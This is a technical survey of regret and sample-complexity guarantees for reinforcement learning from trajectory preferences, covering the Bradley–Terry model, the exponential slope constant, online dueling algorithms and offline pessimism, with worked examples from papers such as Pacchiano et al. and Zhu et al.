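# Regret and sample-complexity guarantees for reinforcement learning from trajectory preferences

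## How learning from compared trajectories is set up and measured

In preference-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns how to act from judgements that one course of behaviour was better than another. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent receives a numerical reward after each action and tries to maximise the total. Writing down a good reward is hard, and agents readily exploit a bad one. People often find it easier to compare two attempts than to grade either of them. The best-known application is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to tune language models. People compare pairs of responses, and the developers fit a scoring model to those comparisons, then train the language model to write responses that score well.

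The theory concerns how many comparisons an agent needs to learn (sample complexity) and how much it loses while learning (regret). Two papers supply its core. In *Dueling RL*, Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021) let the learner choose what to compare. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) start from existing comparisons. Their set-ups are similar enough to describe together.

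### Trajectories, policies and the hidden score

The agent acts in a finite-horizon decision process, where each episode lasts H steps and H is called the horizon. At each step the agent chooses an action, and the environment moves to a next state with probabilities that depend on the current state and the action. A trajectory τ is the full sequence of states and actions in one episode. A policy π is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Running the same policy twice can produce different trajectories, since the policy and the environment may both be random. For a language model, a trajectory is a prompt and its response. Each word fragment can be treated as a step, or the whole response can be treated as a single action with H = 1. Zhu and colleagues begin with the single-action case.

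Behind the judge's verdicts the theory places a hidden number, the score s(τ), and assumes that it is linear:

s(τ) = ⟨φ(τ), w*⟩

The learner can compute φ(τ), a list of d numbers describing the trajectory, but does not know w*, a list of d weights. The formula multiplies the two lists entry by entry and sums the products. For a language model, Zhu and colleagues suggest computing φ with the pre-trained network after removing its last layer. Pacchiano and colleagues allow φ to describe the trajectory as a whole, so the score need not be a sum over steps. The best policy may then have to remember what happened earlier in the episode.

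The Bradley–Terry model turns scores into verdicts:

P(τ₁ beats τ₂) = σ(s(τ₁) − s(τ₂)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is the logistic function. If two trajectories have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. The higher-scoring trajectory is preferred in 73% of comparisons if it leads by 1, 88% if it leads by 2, and more than 99% if it leads by 5.

This formula depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to every score leaves every probability the same, and no amount of data can reveal the constant. If every comparison is between two responses to the same prompt, the constant can even vary from prompt to prompt without changing any probability. Zhu and colleagues remove the ambiguity by requiring the weights to sum to zero. The unknown constant doesn't affect the choice of policy, because it raises all policies equally, but it rules out standard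 methods such as Q-learning, which need to estimate the absolute reward of an action. The learner could detect a change in the scale of the scores, because doubling them all would turn a probability of 73% into 88%.

### Regret, suboptimality gap and sample complexity

Write s(π) for the expected score of a policy and π* for the policy that maximises it. In each of T rounds the learner runs two policies, π₁ and π₂, obtains one trajectory from each, and sees which one the judge prefers. Regret is the total score lost along the way:

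R = sum over rounds of [ s(π*) − (s(π₁) + s(π₂))/2 ]

Both of the compared policies count toward the regret. *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* (Kausik, Mutti and colleagues, 2024) gives a practical reason for this. When a deployed system offers a user two answers, its operators want the user to be happy with either.

The suboptimality gap, s(π*) − s(π̂), measures only the policy π̂ that the learner returns at the end. Sample complexity is the number of comparisons that guarantees a gap below a chosen ε with probability at least 1 − δ. In the online setting the learner gathers comparisons as it goes, so either regret or the gap makes sense as a measure. In the offline setting the comparisons exist before learning starts, so no regret builds up during learning and only the gap applies. The choice of measure depends on how much harm mistakes cause. Steier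 (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of clinical trials, which cannot assign a harmful treatment for thousands of episodes while an algorithm converges, however good its long-run average.

A regret bound yields a sample-complexity bound with little extra work. If regret after T rounds is of order d√T, where d is the number of features, then average regret per round is of order d/√T. Setting this equal to the target gap ε gives T = (d/ε)². With 100 features and a target gap of 0.1, that is a million comparisons, ignoring constants and logarithms. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023) states the general rule that regret of f·T^(1−α) leads to about (f/ε)^(1/α) episodes.

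However, a low average regret over rounds does not identify a single good policy. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) uses the usual method of picking one of the played policies at random; with probability at least 2/3, its gap is at most three times the average. *Optimistic PAC Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that, for the pick to be good with probability 1 − δ, this argument needs the average regret to fall below εδ rather than just ε. At 95% confidence and √T regret, this multiplies the number of rounds by 400. A learner can avoid the extra rounds by returning the mixture of played policies and drawing a new policy from it for every episode, since the mixture's expected score is exactly the average.

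The reverse conversion, from sample complexity to regret, gives a weaker guarantee. A learner that finds an ε-good policy after about 1/ε² rounds and then sticks to it incurs regret during the search and up to ε per round afterwards. The best choice of ε gives regret of order T^(2/3), which is worse than √T.

### Estimating the weights

Both papers estimate w* by maximum likelihood, choosing the weights ŵ that make the observed verdicts most probable. This is ordinary logistic regression with the feature difference φ(τ₁) − φ(τ₂) as the input and the verdict as the label.

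An estimate alone is of little use without some idea of its error, so the learner surrounds it with a confidence set, the weights still compatible with the data. In Pacchiano and colleagues' version it is

C = { w : ‖w − ŵ‖_V ≤ 2κβ }

(They first adjust ŵ so that it respects a known limit on the size of the weights.) The matrix V adds up the feature differences compared so far, and the norm ‖·‖_V counts errors more heavily in directions that many comparisons have probed. The set is therefore an ellipsoid, narrow in those directions and long in directions that few comparisons have probed. If n comparisons all probe the same direction, the width there shrinks like 1/√n. The factor β grows like √d, up to logarithmic factors. Faury, Abeille and colleagues (2020) show in *Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits* that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true weights lie inside the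 set in every round at once. Zhu and colleagues need this guarantee only for a single fixed dataset, which saves some logarithmic factors. An online learner uses the set to find comparisons worth making, while an offline learner uses it to avoid policies that the data do not adequately support.

### The slope constant

The remaining factor in the radius, κ, can dwarf all the others. It is the largest value of 1/σ′(x) over the possible score differences x, where σ′ is the slope of the logistic function. Since 1/σ′(x) = 2 + e^x + e^(−x), it grows exponentially:

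| Largest score difference | How often the leader wins | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | about 5 |
| 5 | 99.3% | about 150 |
| 10 | 99.995% | about 22,000 |

The reason is that near-certain outcomes give the learner almost no information. When one trajectory leads by 10, the judge prefers the other about once in 22,000 comparisons. A learner that sees a thousand identical verdicts cannot tell a lead of 10 from a lead of 12. Faury and colleagues give the example of online advertising, where the probability of a click is about one in a thousand, so κ is around 1,000. An error bound of order κ/√n requires n to grow with κ², so the bottom row of the table corresponds to a factor of nearly half a billion in the number of comparisons.

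Long episodes make this worse. If each step can add 1 to the difference between two trajectories, ten steps are enough to reach that bottom row. The definition that Pacchiano and colleagues use can also understate κ, because it takes the maximum over feature vectors of length at most B, although the difference between two such vectors can have length 2B. With the bounds on features and weights both equal to 1, κ is 9.5 over the wider range and 5 over the narrower one.

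For logistic bandits, the simpler problem in which a learner picks single options and sees success or failure, much of the dependence on κ came from loose proofs. Faury and colleagues reduced the regret bound from κ√T to d√T plus a term in κ that grows only logarithmically with T. *Instance-Wise Minimax-Optimal Algorithms for Logistic Bandits* (Abeille, Faury and Calauzènes, 2020) improved this to d√(T/κ) in favourable cases, with a matching lower bound, so a large κ can reduce regret. But these papers measure regret as lost probability of success. Where the logistic curve is flat, a large error in the score barely changes that probability, so it adds little regret. When regret is measured in score, the same error counts in full, so the improvement does not automatically carry over.

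### Two regrets, and a test of their equivalence

Pacchiano and colleagues define a second regret alongside the one in scores. It counts, for each round, how far the best policy's chance of beating each of the two played policies exceeds one half:

R_pref = sum over rounds of [ P(π* beats π₁) + P(π* beats π₂) − 1 ]/2

They prove that the policy with the highest expected score is also the right benchmark here. They also show that when φ(τ) and w* have length at most 1, preference regret is between 0.13 and 0.5 times score regret, because the logistic curve is nearly straight over such a short range. Over a wide range, the two regrets can differ much more. Policies that score 10 and 100 points below the best each add about 0.5 per round to preference regret, but the second adds ten times as much as the first to score regret.

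There is a more basic problem with reading R_pref as a record of lost duels. The paper defines the chance that one policy beats another by putting their mean scores into the logistic function: P(π₁ beats π₂) = σ(s(π₁) − s(π₂)). Running the two policies and comparing the trajectories they produce gives a different number. Suppose policy A scores 10 with probability 0.2 and otherwise 0, while policy B always scores 1. The means are 2 and 1, so by the paper's definition A beats B 73% of the time. In actual duels A wins

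0.2 × σ(9) + 0.8 × σ(−1) ≈ 0.2 × 1.00 + 0.8 × 0.27 ≈ 0.42

or about 42%. The better policy by score loses most of its comparisons.

A remark in *Preference learning made easy* (2025) helps explain the mismatch. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a policy's mean score equals, up to a constant, its average log-odds of winning. A's log-odds against B are +9 in a fifth of cases and −1 in the rest, which averages to +1. If we average probabilities instead, the large advantage can count for no more than 100%, so the frequent small disadvantages bring A's average below 50%.

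Win rates can also favour a risky action over a safe one with a higher mean score. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) compares a safe action that always scores 0 with a risky one that scores 1 nine times in ten and −20 otherwise. The risky action has a mean score of −1.1, but it wins 90% of comparisons if the judge makes no errors and about 66% under the Bradley–Terry model. An algorithm that follows win rates therefore moves towards the risky action.

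The bounds on score regret still hold, because the verdicts in Pacchiano and colleagues' model come from individual trajectories and the estimate of w* treats them that way. But the equivalence of the two regrets only relates mean score to a transformation of mean score, so it does not guarantee what share of duels a judge would award to the learned policy.

The two goals coincide when the environment is deterministic and the learner may choose any policy. The best policy then always produces the highest-scoring trajectory, which wins at least half of its duels against any other. If the learner's choice of policies is restricted, the goals can differ even when Bradley–Terry holds exactly. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives an example with three responses that score 0, 2.20 and 0.69. A policy that gives the first response two thirds of the time and the second one third of the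 time has a mean score of 0.73. A policy that always gives the third response has a lower mean, 0.69, but wins 50.5% of duels against the first policy. The KL penalty in RLHF, which penalizes moving the model's output probabilities away from those of a reference policy, can also make the goals differ.

### Where the problem came from

The subject grew out of dueling bandits, the one-state version of the problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks two options and sees only which one wins. Yisong Yue and Thorsten Joachims applied dueling bandits to information retrieval in 2009. *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Novoseller, Wei and colleagues, 2019) extended the idea to trajectories and proved the first regret guarantee. Its algorithm samples two models of the environment from its posterior, runs the best policy for each, and updates the posterior with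 the resulting preference. Regret grows like S√(2AT log A) for S states, A actions and T steps, but this guarantee is only asymptotic and assumes that the probability of winning rises linearly with the score difference. *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gave the first analysis for a finite number of comparisons. Its method runs a dueling-bandit algorithm in every state, working backwards from the last step, and needs about H²SA/ε² comparisons with a simulator that can start from any state. The paper also showed that there may be no unique best policy when preferences are deterministic, meaning that the higher-scoring trajectory always wins.

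Three policies can beat one another in a cycle even when their mean scores are equal. Suppose the first scores 2, 4 or 9 with equal probability, the second 1, 6 or 8, and the third 3, 5 or 7. Each has a mean of 5, but the first beats the second with probability 5/9, as does the second against the third and the third against the first. The cycle can persist with a noisy judge. If the scores are multiplied by ten, a Bradley–Terry judge almost always prefers the higher-scoring trajectory. Xu and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that a policy with a higher mean also wins more often, by a margin at least proportional to its lead in mean score. This assumption holds under the linear model of Novoseller and colleagues, but Bradley–Terry preferences over trajectories do not guarantee it, as policy A above shows.

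One could instead look for a policy that no other policy beats on average, which exists even when preferences are cyclic. Xu and colleagues did not pursue this because finding such a policy usually requires handling an exponential number of policies. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) has since shown that a linear program finds one in time polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, under a standard condition on the environment. However, it compares single steps and averages these preferences over the long run, instead of comparing whole trajectories.

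## Regret bounds when the learner chooses which trajectories to compare

A learner that picks its own comparisons learns most from comparing unfamiliar policies, but it has to run them to compare them, and bad ones add to its regret. Pacchiano and colleagues deal with this by ruling out policies that are clearly worse than some other policy, then comparing the two remaining policies whose difference is most uncertain.

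### The algorithm for a known environment

Suppose the learner knows how the environment responds to every action and lacks only the scores. It can then compute φ(π), the average feature vector of the trajectories that policy π produces. The policy's expected score is ⟨φ(π), w*⟩. Each round has five steps:

1. Estimate the weights by maximum likelihood from all verdicts so far. Call the estimate ŵ.
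2. Keep every policy that no other policy clearly beats. A policy π stays if, for every other policy π′, ⟨φ(π) − φ(π′), ŵ⟩ + γ‖φ(π) − φ(π′)‖_{V⁻¹} ≥ 0.
3. Among the kept policies, find the pair π₁, π₂ with the largest uncertainty u = ‖φ(π₁) − φ(π₂)‖_{V⁻¹}.
4. Run each of the two once and record one bit: which trajectory the judge prefers.
5. Add the new feature difference to V, the record of directions probed so far.

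In step 2, ⟨φ(π) − φ(π′), ŵ⟩ is π's estimated lead over π′, and the other term is a margin of error. The margin is small if earlier comparisons have probed the direction in which the two policies differ. Its multiplier γ is of order κ√d, like the radius of the confidence set. For example, if π trails by an estimated 3 points and the margin is 5, the learner keeps π, but drops it once further comparisons cut the margin to 2. The learner repeats the test from scratch in each round, so a dropped policy can return if the estimate changes.

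### Why the regret is small

With high probability the true weights lie in the confidence set in every round, and the rest of the argument assumes that they do.

The best policy π* then always remains after step 2, because its true lead over any other policy is at least zero and the estimated lead falls short of the true one by at most the margin of error.

Any policy π₁ that the learner plays is also in the kept set, so it passed the test against π*. The estimated lead of π* over π₁ is therefore at most one margin, and the true lead can exceed the estimate by at most one more. This limits the loss from playing π₁ to 2γ‖φ(π*) − φ(π₁)‖_{V⁻¹}, which is at most 2γu because π* and π₁ are both in the kept set and the learner chose the most uncertain pair in that set. The same bound holds for π₂, and the learner doesn't need to know which kept policy is best.

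The last step is to show that the sum of the uncertainties grows slowly. With a single feature and differences of length 1, the uncertainty after t comparisons is about 1/√t, which sums to about 2√T over T rounds. With d features, the learner has to reduce uncertainty in d directions. Pacchiano and colleagues use a standard determinant bound to show that the squared uncertainties sum to at most 2d log(1 + TB/d), where B limits the length of the feature vectors. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the uncertainties sum to at most √(2dT log(1 + TB/d)). Multiplying by 2γ gives regret of order κd√T, up to logarithms.

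Their Theorem 1 gives the bound in full:

R ≤ (4κβ + 2α) √(2dT log(1 + TB/(κd)))

The factor β covers the noise in the verdicts. The factor α covers a subtler error: regret depends on a policy's average features, while the judge sees only one random trajectory from each policy. Both grow like √d. (The proof needs a somewhat wider margin than the printed algorithm uses, which changes the constant 4 but not the rate.)

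The numbers of states and actions don't appear in the bound. The horizon affects it only indirectly, because longer episodes can lengthen the feature vectors and widen the range of scores, which raises κ. The d√T rate is close to the best possible, since linear bandits, a simpler problem, have a lower bound of that order. A remark after the theorem puts κ under a square root, but the theorem's formula contains κ multiplied by √d. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise quotes the result as κd√T.

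### Learning the environment as well

If the learner doesn't know the transition probabilities, it estimates them by counting how often each state–action pair led to each next state. It then widens the margins for policies that visit rarely tried pairs. Theorem 2 bounds the regret by a sum of three terms, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. The last column gives each term's multiple of √T, ignoring constants and logarithms, for 10 features, 10 steps, 100 states, 10 actions and score differences of up to 10.

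| Term | What it pays for | Multiple of √T |
|---|---|---|
| κd√T | Learning the weights from verdicts | 220,000 |
| H²√(SAdT) | Estimating transitions from visit counts | 10,000 |
| H^(3/2)·S√(AdT) | Making those estimates hold for all policies at once | 32,000 |

In this example, near-certain comparison outcomes increase the regret bound far more than not knowing the environment does. The paper's abstract gives a different rate for unknown transitions and omits κ. The "S" in the abstract's bound for known transitions appears to be the limit on the length of w*, not the number of states.

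### Why nobody can run the algorithm

Some trajectory scores are non-Markovian and aren't sums over steps. For example, a robot might score well only if it visits each room exactly once. With such scores, the learner has to consider policies that depend on the entire history.

With two states, two actions and ten steps, there are about 700,000 possible histories, and a deterministic policy can choose either action after each one, so there are 2 to the power of about 700,000 policies. The regret bound holds despite this because only the optimal policies for possible scores matter, and a manageable number of representatives can approximate those. But the learner must still search all of the policies in steps 2 and 3.

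Wu and Sun (2023) point out in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* that dynamic programming, which finds a best policy by working backwards from the last step, can't find the most uncertain pair of policies, even when scores are sums over steps. Theorem 1 therefore gives the number of comparisons that contain enough information, but not a practical way to use them.

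### Beyond linear scores

The analysis above also needs a short, known list of features. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Human-in-the-loop*, assume only that the true preference probabilities and transitions belong to known classes of functions. Their algorithm still discards beaten policies and compares the most uncertain pair.

They use the eluder dimension in place of d. This is the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which, for each input, some two functions in the class nearly agree on all the earlier inputs but differ noticeably on that one. For linear functions of d features, it is about d. Their regret bound grows like √T, with a factor that depends on the eluder dimensions and sizes of the two classes but not on the number of states. In the linear case, the bound is within a factor of √H of their lower bound.

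They also measure regret by the share of duels lost, averaged over the trajectories that both policies produce. By this measure, a policy that wins only 42% of its duels is worse than its opponent, even if its mean score is higher.

The slope constant κ does not worsen the regret bound when preference probabilities are linear in the features. For logistic preferences, Chen and colleagues bound the eluder dimension by d times the square of the ratio between the steepest and shallowest slopes. That ratio is κ/4, and the regret bound is again proportional to κ.

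Extra verdicts on the same trajectories reduce the regret from learning preferences but not the regret from learning transitions, because they provide no new information about the environment. Chen and colleagues also consider comparing n trajectories at once, with a verdict on every pair. For the same total number of trajectories, this divides the preference part of the regret by √n. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) shows a similar reduction, by a factor of √M, when M judges compare the same pair, though imperfect judges also add a separate error term.

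Mao, Fan and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Hardness of PbRL*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, prove a √T bound for broad function classes with a form of Q-learning called Recursive Trajectory-based Preference Q-Learning. Their complexity measure, the Dual Episodic Eluder Dimension, accounts for both the length of the trajectories and the fact that the feedback is comparative. In a linear MDP, where rewards and transitions are linear in d known features of the state and action, it is of order dH. Their κ is the reciprocal of the one used here, so in the present notation their regret bound is

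dH√T · max(H^(3/2), κ)

They conclude that learning from preferences is not fundamentally less efficient than learning from numerical rewards. This is a fair conclusion about the dependence on T and d. But when each of ten steps can add 1 to the score difference, H^(3/2) is about 32 and κ is about 22,000, so the factor specific to preferences dominates.

### Algorithms that run, and ask less often

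Wu and Sun gave the first polynomial-time algorithm with sublinear regret for this problem. It works in linear MDPs and requires the score to be a sum over steps. The learner fits the weights by maximum likelihood and adds random noise to them, with more noise in directions that few comparisons have probed. The noisy weights still assign a reward to each step, so the learner can plan with ordinary dynamic programming. The noise sometimes makes an unfamiliar policy look good, and the learner tries it. This exploration replaces the search over pairs of policies.

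The learner compares a trajectory from its current policy with one from the previous round's policy. Two trajectories from the same policy would become nearly identical as the policy converged, so comparing them would reveal little. To reduce the number of queries to the judge, the learner first draws pairs of plausible weight vectors and computes the score difference between the two trajectories under each vector. It queries the judge only if the two results in a pair differ, on average, by more than a threshold ε.

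Choosing ε = T^(−b), for b between 0 and 1/2, gives regret of order T^(1−b) with T^(2b) queries. Ignoring all other factors, b = 1/2 gives regret of 1,000 over a million rounds, with a query in every round. With b = 1/4, the learner makes only 1,000 queries, but regret rises to about 32,000. A lower bound for contextual dueling bandits, a special case, shows that no algorithm can improve this trade-off's dependence on T. The number of queries matters because human judgement is expensive. Wu and Sun note that InstructGPT, an early language model trained with RLHF, used only about 30,000 pieces of human feedback.

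In exchange for feasible computation, the leading regret term becomes order d³H^(5/2)√((κ + B²)T), where B now limits the length of the weights. With 100 features, going from d to d³ multiplies the bound by 10,000, but κ is now under a square root. Wu and Sun expect the dependence on d and H can be improved.

Later algorithms also use randomness. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* uses any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that has a guarantee for planning, and accounts for the error this introduces. In *Best Policy Learning From Trajectory Preference Feedback*, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026) sample from a posterior over rewards and transitions, and bound the final policy's suboptimality gap, averaged over the prior.

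Linear MDPs are themselves restrictive, since the number of features needed to describe an environment can grow with its number of states. Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026), in *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback*, replace the linear functions with smooth ones from the Matérn family, a standard class in statistics. Their algorithm, PROSTO, runs in polynomial time and learns from one bit per episode. Its regret after K episodes is of order

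K^(1 − (b−1)²/(2b(b+1)))

where b > 1 is larger for smoother functions. For very smooth functions the exponent approaches 1/2. At b = 2 it is 11/12, which is technically sublinear but very slow: halving the average regret takes about 4,000 times as many episodes, compared with four times as many under a √K bound.

### Are comparisons harder to learn from than rewards?

Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) convert preference problems into reward problems that existing algorithms already solve. In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, they use this to argue that learning from preferences is mostly no harder than learning from rewards, contrary to Xu and colleagues, who had called it "much harder".

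One method for preferences that come from a hidden score puts an interface between the judge and a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The interface runs a random policy once to obtain a reference trajectory and keeps a set of score functions that fit the judge's verdicts. When the algorithm needs the reward of a new trajectory, the interface checks whether these functions give roughly the same score difference between that trajectory and the reference. If they do, the interface returns that difference. Otherwise, the judge compares the two trajectories many times, and the interface converts the win rate into a score difference.

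If the algorithm tolerates small errors in the rewards, it needs no more episodes than it would with real rewards. The only addition is queries to the judge, and their number is of order κ²d²/g² for a score with d features, where g is the reward error that the algorithm tolerates. For an environment with finitely many states and actions, g can be of order ε/H. The κ² factor makes the number of queries very large when scores are widely spread. The result concerns the quality of the final policy, not regret.

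Wang and colleagues prove that the conversion fails if the judge makes no errors. Suppose one policy always produces a medium trajectory, while another produces a good one or a bad one with equal probability. The second policy is better on average if the good, medium and bad trajectories score 10, 1 and 0, but worse if they score 10, 9 and 0. A perfect judge gives the same verdicts in both cases. With a noisy judge, the learner can infer how far apart the scores are from the error rate, but only if it knows how score differences translate into error probabilities. Wang and colleagues show that without this knowledge, the best policy can also be impossible to identify.

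Wang and colleagues' other reduction handles preferences that no score explains. The goal is a policy that no other policy beats on average, known as a von Neumann winner. It may have to be randomized. For example, if three policies beat one another in a cycle, each with the same probability, playing each a third of the time wins half of the duels against any of the three. A von Neumann winner is an equilibrium strategy in a two-player game where each player runs a policy and the judge picks the winner, so they apply methods for learning equilibria. If the verdict depends only on the final states, the two players can learn independently, and the computation is efficient in environments with finitely many states or linear structure. They also have a guarantee for verdicts on whole trajectories, but not the same computational efficiency.

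### Removing the exponential dependence on the range of scores

The factor κ, which grows exponentially, recurs in these bounds. In 2024, Tengyang Xie and colleagues conjectured that online RLHF might be unable to avoid it. In *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025; a different team from the 2022 one) showed that it can, at least under the assumptions of their theorem.

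They trace the problem to the choice of opponent. Suppose the best response to a prompt scores 10 points more than the initial model's response, and the current candidate scores 8 points more. Many earlier methods draw the opponent from the initial model. The best response then loses about once in 22,000 comparisons and the candidate about once in 3,000, so telling them apart takes thousands of comparisons. If the opponent is instead at the candidate's level, the best response wins 88% of the time and the candidate 50%, so a few dozen comparisons are enough.

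The SE-POPO algorithm works in stages. In each stage, the learner looks for a policy that beats a fixed opponent as often as possible, and that policy then becomes the opponent for the next stage. To encourage exploration, earlier methods favour score functions under which some policy could achieve a high score, whereas SE-POPO favours those under which some policy could achieve a high win rate against the current opponent.

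A weak opponent is still useful at the start. The best policy would beat it almost every time, and the learned policy comes close to that win rate, so the learned policy must be better than the opponent by at least a constant amount. After about R stages, where R is the range of scores, the opponent is good enough for the final step. Chen and colleagues (2025) prove that if a response leads the opponent by at most one point, its shortfall in score is at most 20R times its shortfall in win probability, so the factor is now linear in R instead of exponential.

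The total number of samples is of order dR⁷/ε², up to a factor for the size of the function class. Ignoring constants, R⁷ is smaller than e^(2R), the growth rate of κ², once R reaches about 7, but it is smaller than e^R only once R reaches about 22.

The theorem also assumes that the preference probabilities are linear in d features, which isn't generally true when the scores are linear and the preferences are logistic. An appendix extends the result to a general complexity measure, but the growth in R then stays polynomial only if that measure doesn't grow exponentially in R. The 2022 bound for logistic preferences does grow exponentially.

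Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a simplified version on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with a reward model in place of human judges. They compared it with iterative DPO, which trains the language model directly on fresh comparisons without a bonus for exploration, and with XPO, Xie and colleagues' method, which has a bonus based on scores. These are the results after three rounds of training:

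| Method | Win rate, held-out prompts | Win rate, AlpacaEval prompts | AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark | Average length of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 72.4% | 91.3% | 36.1% | 2,257 |
| XPO | 73.0% | 91.8% | 38.2% | 2,346 |
| SE-POPO | 73.3% | 92.4% | 40.1% | 2,358 |

The two win-rate columns use the training reward model as the judge, and SE-POPO gains about one percentage point over iterative DPO there. It gains four points on the public benchmark, which uses a different judge. The simplified version leaves out part of the bonus because computing it was too slow, and the remaining part favours longer answers. None of these comparisons varies the range of scores, so they don't test the exponential claim directly.

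In a smaller experiment that comes closer to testing the mechanism, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran iterative DPO with the second response coming from either the current model or the initial one. After the third round, the two versions beat the initial model at similar rates (91.2% and 89.4%), but their average rewards differed much more (−0.02 and −2.63). (The paper's table swaps these two rewards, but its text and main results support this order.) Once a model beat the initial one about nine times in ten, further comparisons with that weaker model did little to improve it.

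## Guarantees from a fixed set of comparisons, and the case for pessimism

When the set of comparisons is fixed, the learner cannot try out a promising policy to check its estimated score. Zhu and colleagues show that a learner that picks the policy with the highest estimated score can choose a poor policy however many comparisons it has. They propose pessimism, which means rating each policy by the lowest score that is consistent with the data.

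### What the estimate gets right

The dataset holds n comparisons, each with a prompt, two responses and a verdict. Let x be the feature difference between the two responses, and let Σ be the average of the matrices xxᵀ over the dataset (up to regularization, the matrix V from the online setting divided by n). Lemma 3.1 in Zhu and colleagues' paper bounds the error of the maximum-likelihood estimate. With probability at least 1 − δ,

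‖ŵ − w*‖_Σ ≤ C·κ·√((d + log(1/δ))/n)

where C is a universal constant. (The full lemma adds a small multiple of the identity to Σ, which keeps the later formulas usable when some directions have no data.)

The square of the norm on the left is the average squared error in the predicted score differences over the pairs in the dataset. So the lemma guarantees accurate predictions for the pairs that somebody compared, but not for pairs that differ in ways the dataset doesn't cover.

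The printed lemma understates κ in the same way that Pacchiano and colleagues' definition does. If the features have length at most L and the weights have length at most B, the lemma uses exp(LB), while its proof correctly uses exp(2LB). With LB = 5, κ is about 150 in the lemma and about 22,000 in the proof.

### Four actions and one misleading verdict

Zhu and colleagues' counterexample has one prompt and four actions, with true weights (−1, 0.1, 0.9). The dataset contains n − 1 comparisons of actions 1 and 2, and one of actions 2 and 3.

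| Action | Features | True score | Estimated score after a misleading verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | about 1.5 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1 | about 1.4 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | about 0.1 |

Actions 1 and 2 differ only in their second feature, so comparing them reveals only the second weight. All the evidence about the first weight comes from the single comparison of actions 2 and 3. Action 3 is better by one point, but the judge prefers action 2 with probability 0.27. If the judge does so, maximum likelihood raises the first weight until w reaches its maximum length, which is 2 here. The estimate of that weight is then about 1.4, while its true value is −1.

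The greedy policy now picks action 1 and loses 1 point compared with action 4. If the estimate of the second weight is negative, the policy picks action 2 and loses 1.1. More comparisons of actions 1 and 2 don't help, and the expected loss settles near 0.27 as n grows. Theorem 3.9 is stated as a lower bound of 0.1 on the loss for every n > 1, although the printed proof assumes n > 500.

This is consistent with the lemma. The first weight is off by 2.4, but it affects only one of the n comparisons, so it adds only 2.4/√n to the error that the lemma measures, or about 0.11 at n = 500.

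A pessimistic learner starts from the same estimate ŵ but subtracts a penalty from each policy's estimated score:

pessimistic score of π = ⟨φ(π) − v, ŵ⟩ − f·‖φ(π) − v‖_{Σ⁻¹}

Here φ(π) is the policy's average feature vector, f is the error bound from the lemma, and v is a reference vector, which we can set to zero for now. The formula gives the lowest score that any weights in the confidence set assign to the policy.

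For action 4 the norm stays close to 1, so the penalty shrinks with f, like 1/√n. For actions 1 and 2 the norm grows like √n, because only one of the n comparisons involves the first weight. This growth cancels the fall in f, so the penalty never shrinks. As long as the confidence set contains the true weights, the pessimistic scores of actions 1 and 2 can't exceed their true scores, −0.9 and −1. Action 3 has no features, so its pessimistic score is 0. The learner therefore picks action 3 while data are scarce, which scores 0.1 less than the best action, and switches to action 4 once the penalty for action 4 is small enough.

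Zhu and colleagues simulated this example with n from 10 to 500, with 100 runs at each size. The estimate converged in the Σ-norm, but the greedy policy stayed bad. The loss of the pessimistic policy shrank towards zero.

But the example depends on a peculiar dataset, which contains exactly one comparison of actions 2 and 3 however large n becomes. If 1% of the comparisons were of that pair instead, a dataset of 10,000 would include about 100 of them, and the chance that action 2 wins at least half would be about one in a million. The greedy policy would then almost certainly pick action 4. So the theorem shows that greedy choice fails when coverage is poor, and it isn't an objection to maximum likelihood as such.

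### The general guarantee

Theorem 3.2 bounds the suboptimality gap of the pessimistic policy. When Σ is invertible, it reads

gap ≤ C·κ·√((d + log(1/δ))/n) · ‖φ(π*) − v‖_{Σ⁻¹}

The last factor measures how well the data cover the best policy, with larger values meaning worse coverage. It depends only on that policy's average features, so the data needn't cover bad policies or the best policy's response to every prompt. If the data don't cover the best policy, the theorem still holds with any other policy in its place, so the learner does nearly as well as any policy that the data do cover.

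The coverage factor can cancel the advantage of the √(d/n) rate over the d/√n rate of online learning. If the compared pairs have feature differences of length 1, spread evenly over d directions, then the coverage of a unit vector is √d and the gap is again of order d/√n.

The proof splits the gap into three parts:

1. The true score of π* minus its pessimistic score. This is at most twice the radius f times the coverage factor.
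2. The pessimistic score of π* minus that of the returned policy. This is at most zero, because the learner returned the policy with the highest pessimistic score.
3. The pessimistic score of the returned policy minus its true score. This is at most zero whenever the confidence set contains the true weights.

Only uncertainty about the best policy remains. For a greedy learner, the third part would contain the error in the estimated score of the policy it picked, and it tends to pick policies whose scores it has overestimated.

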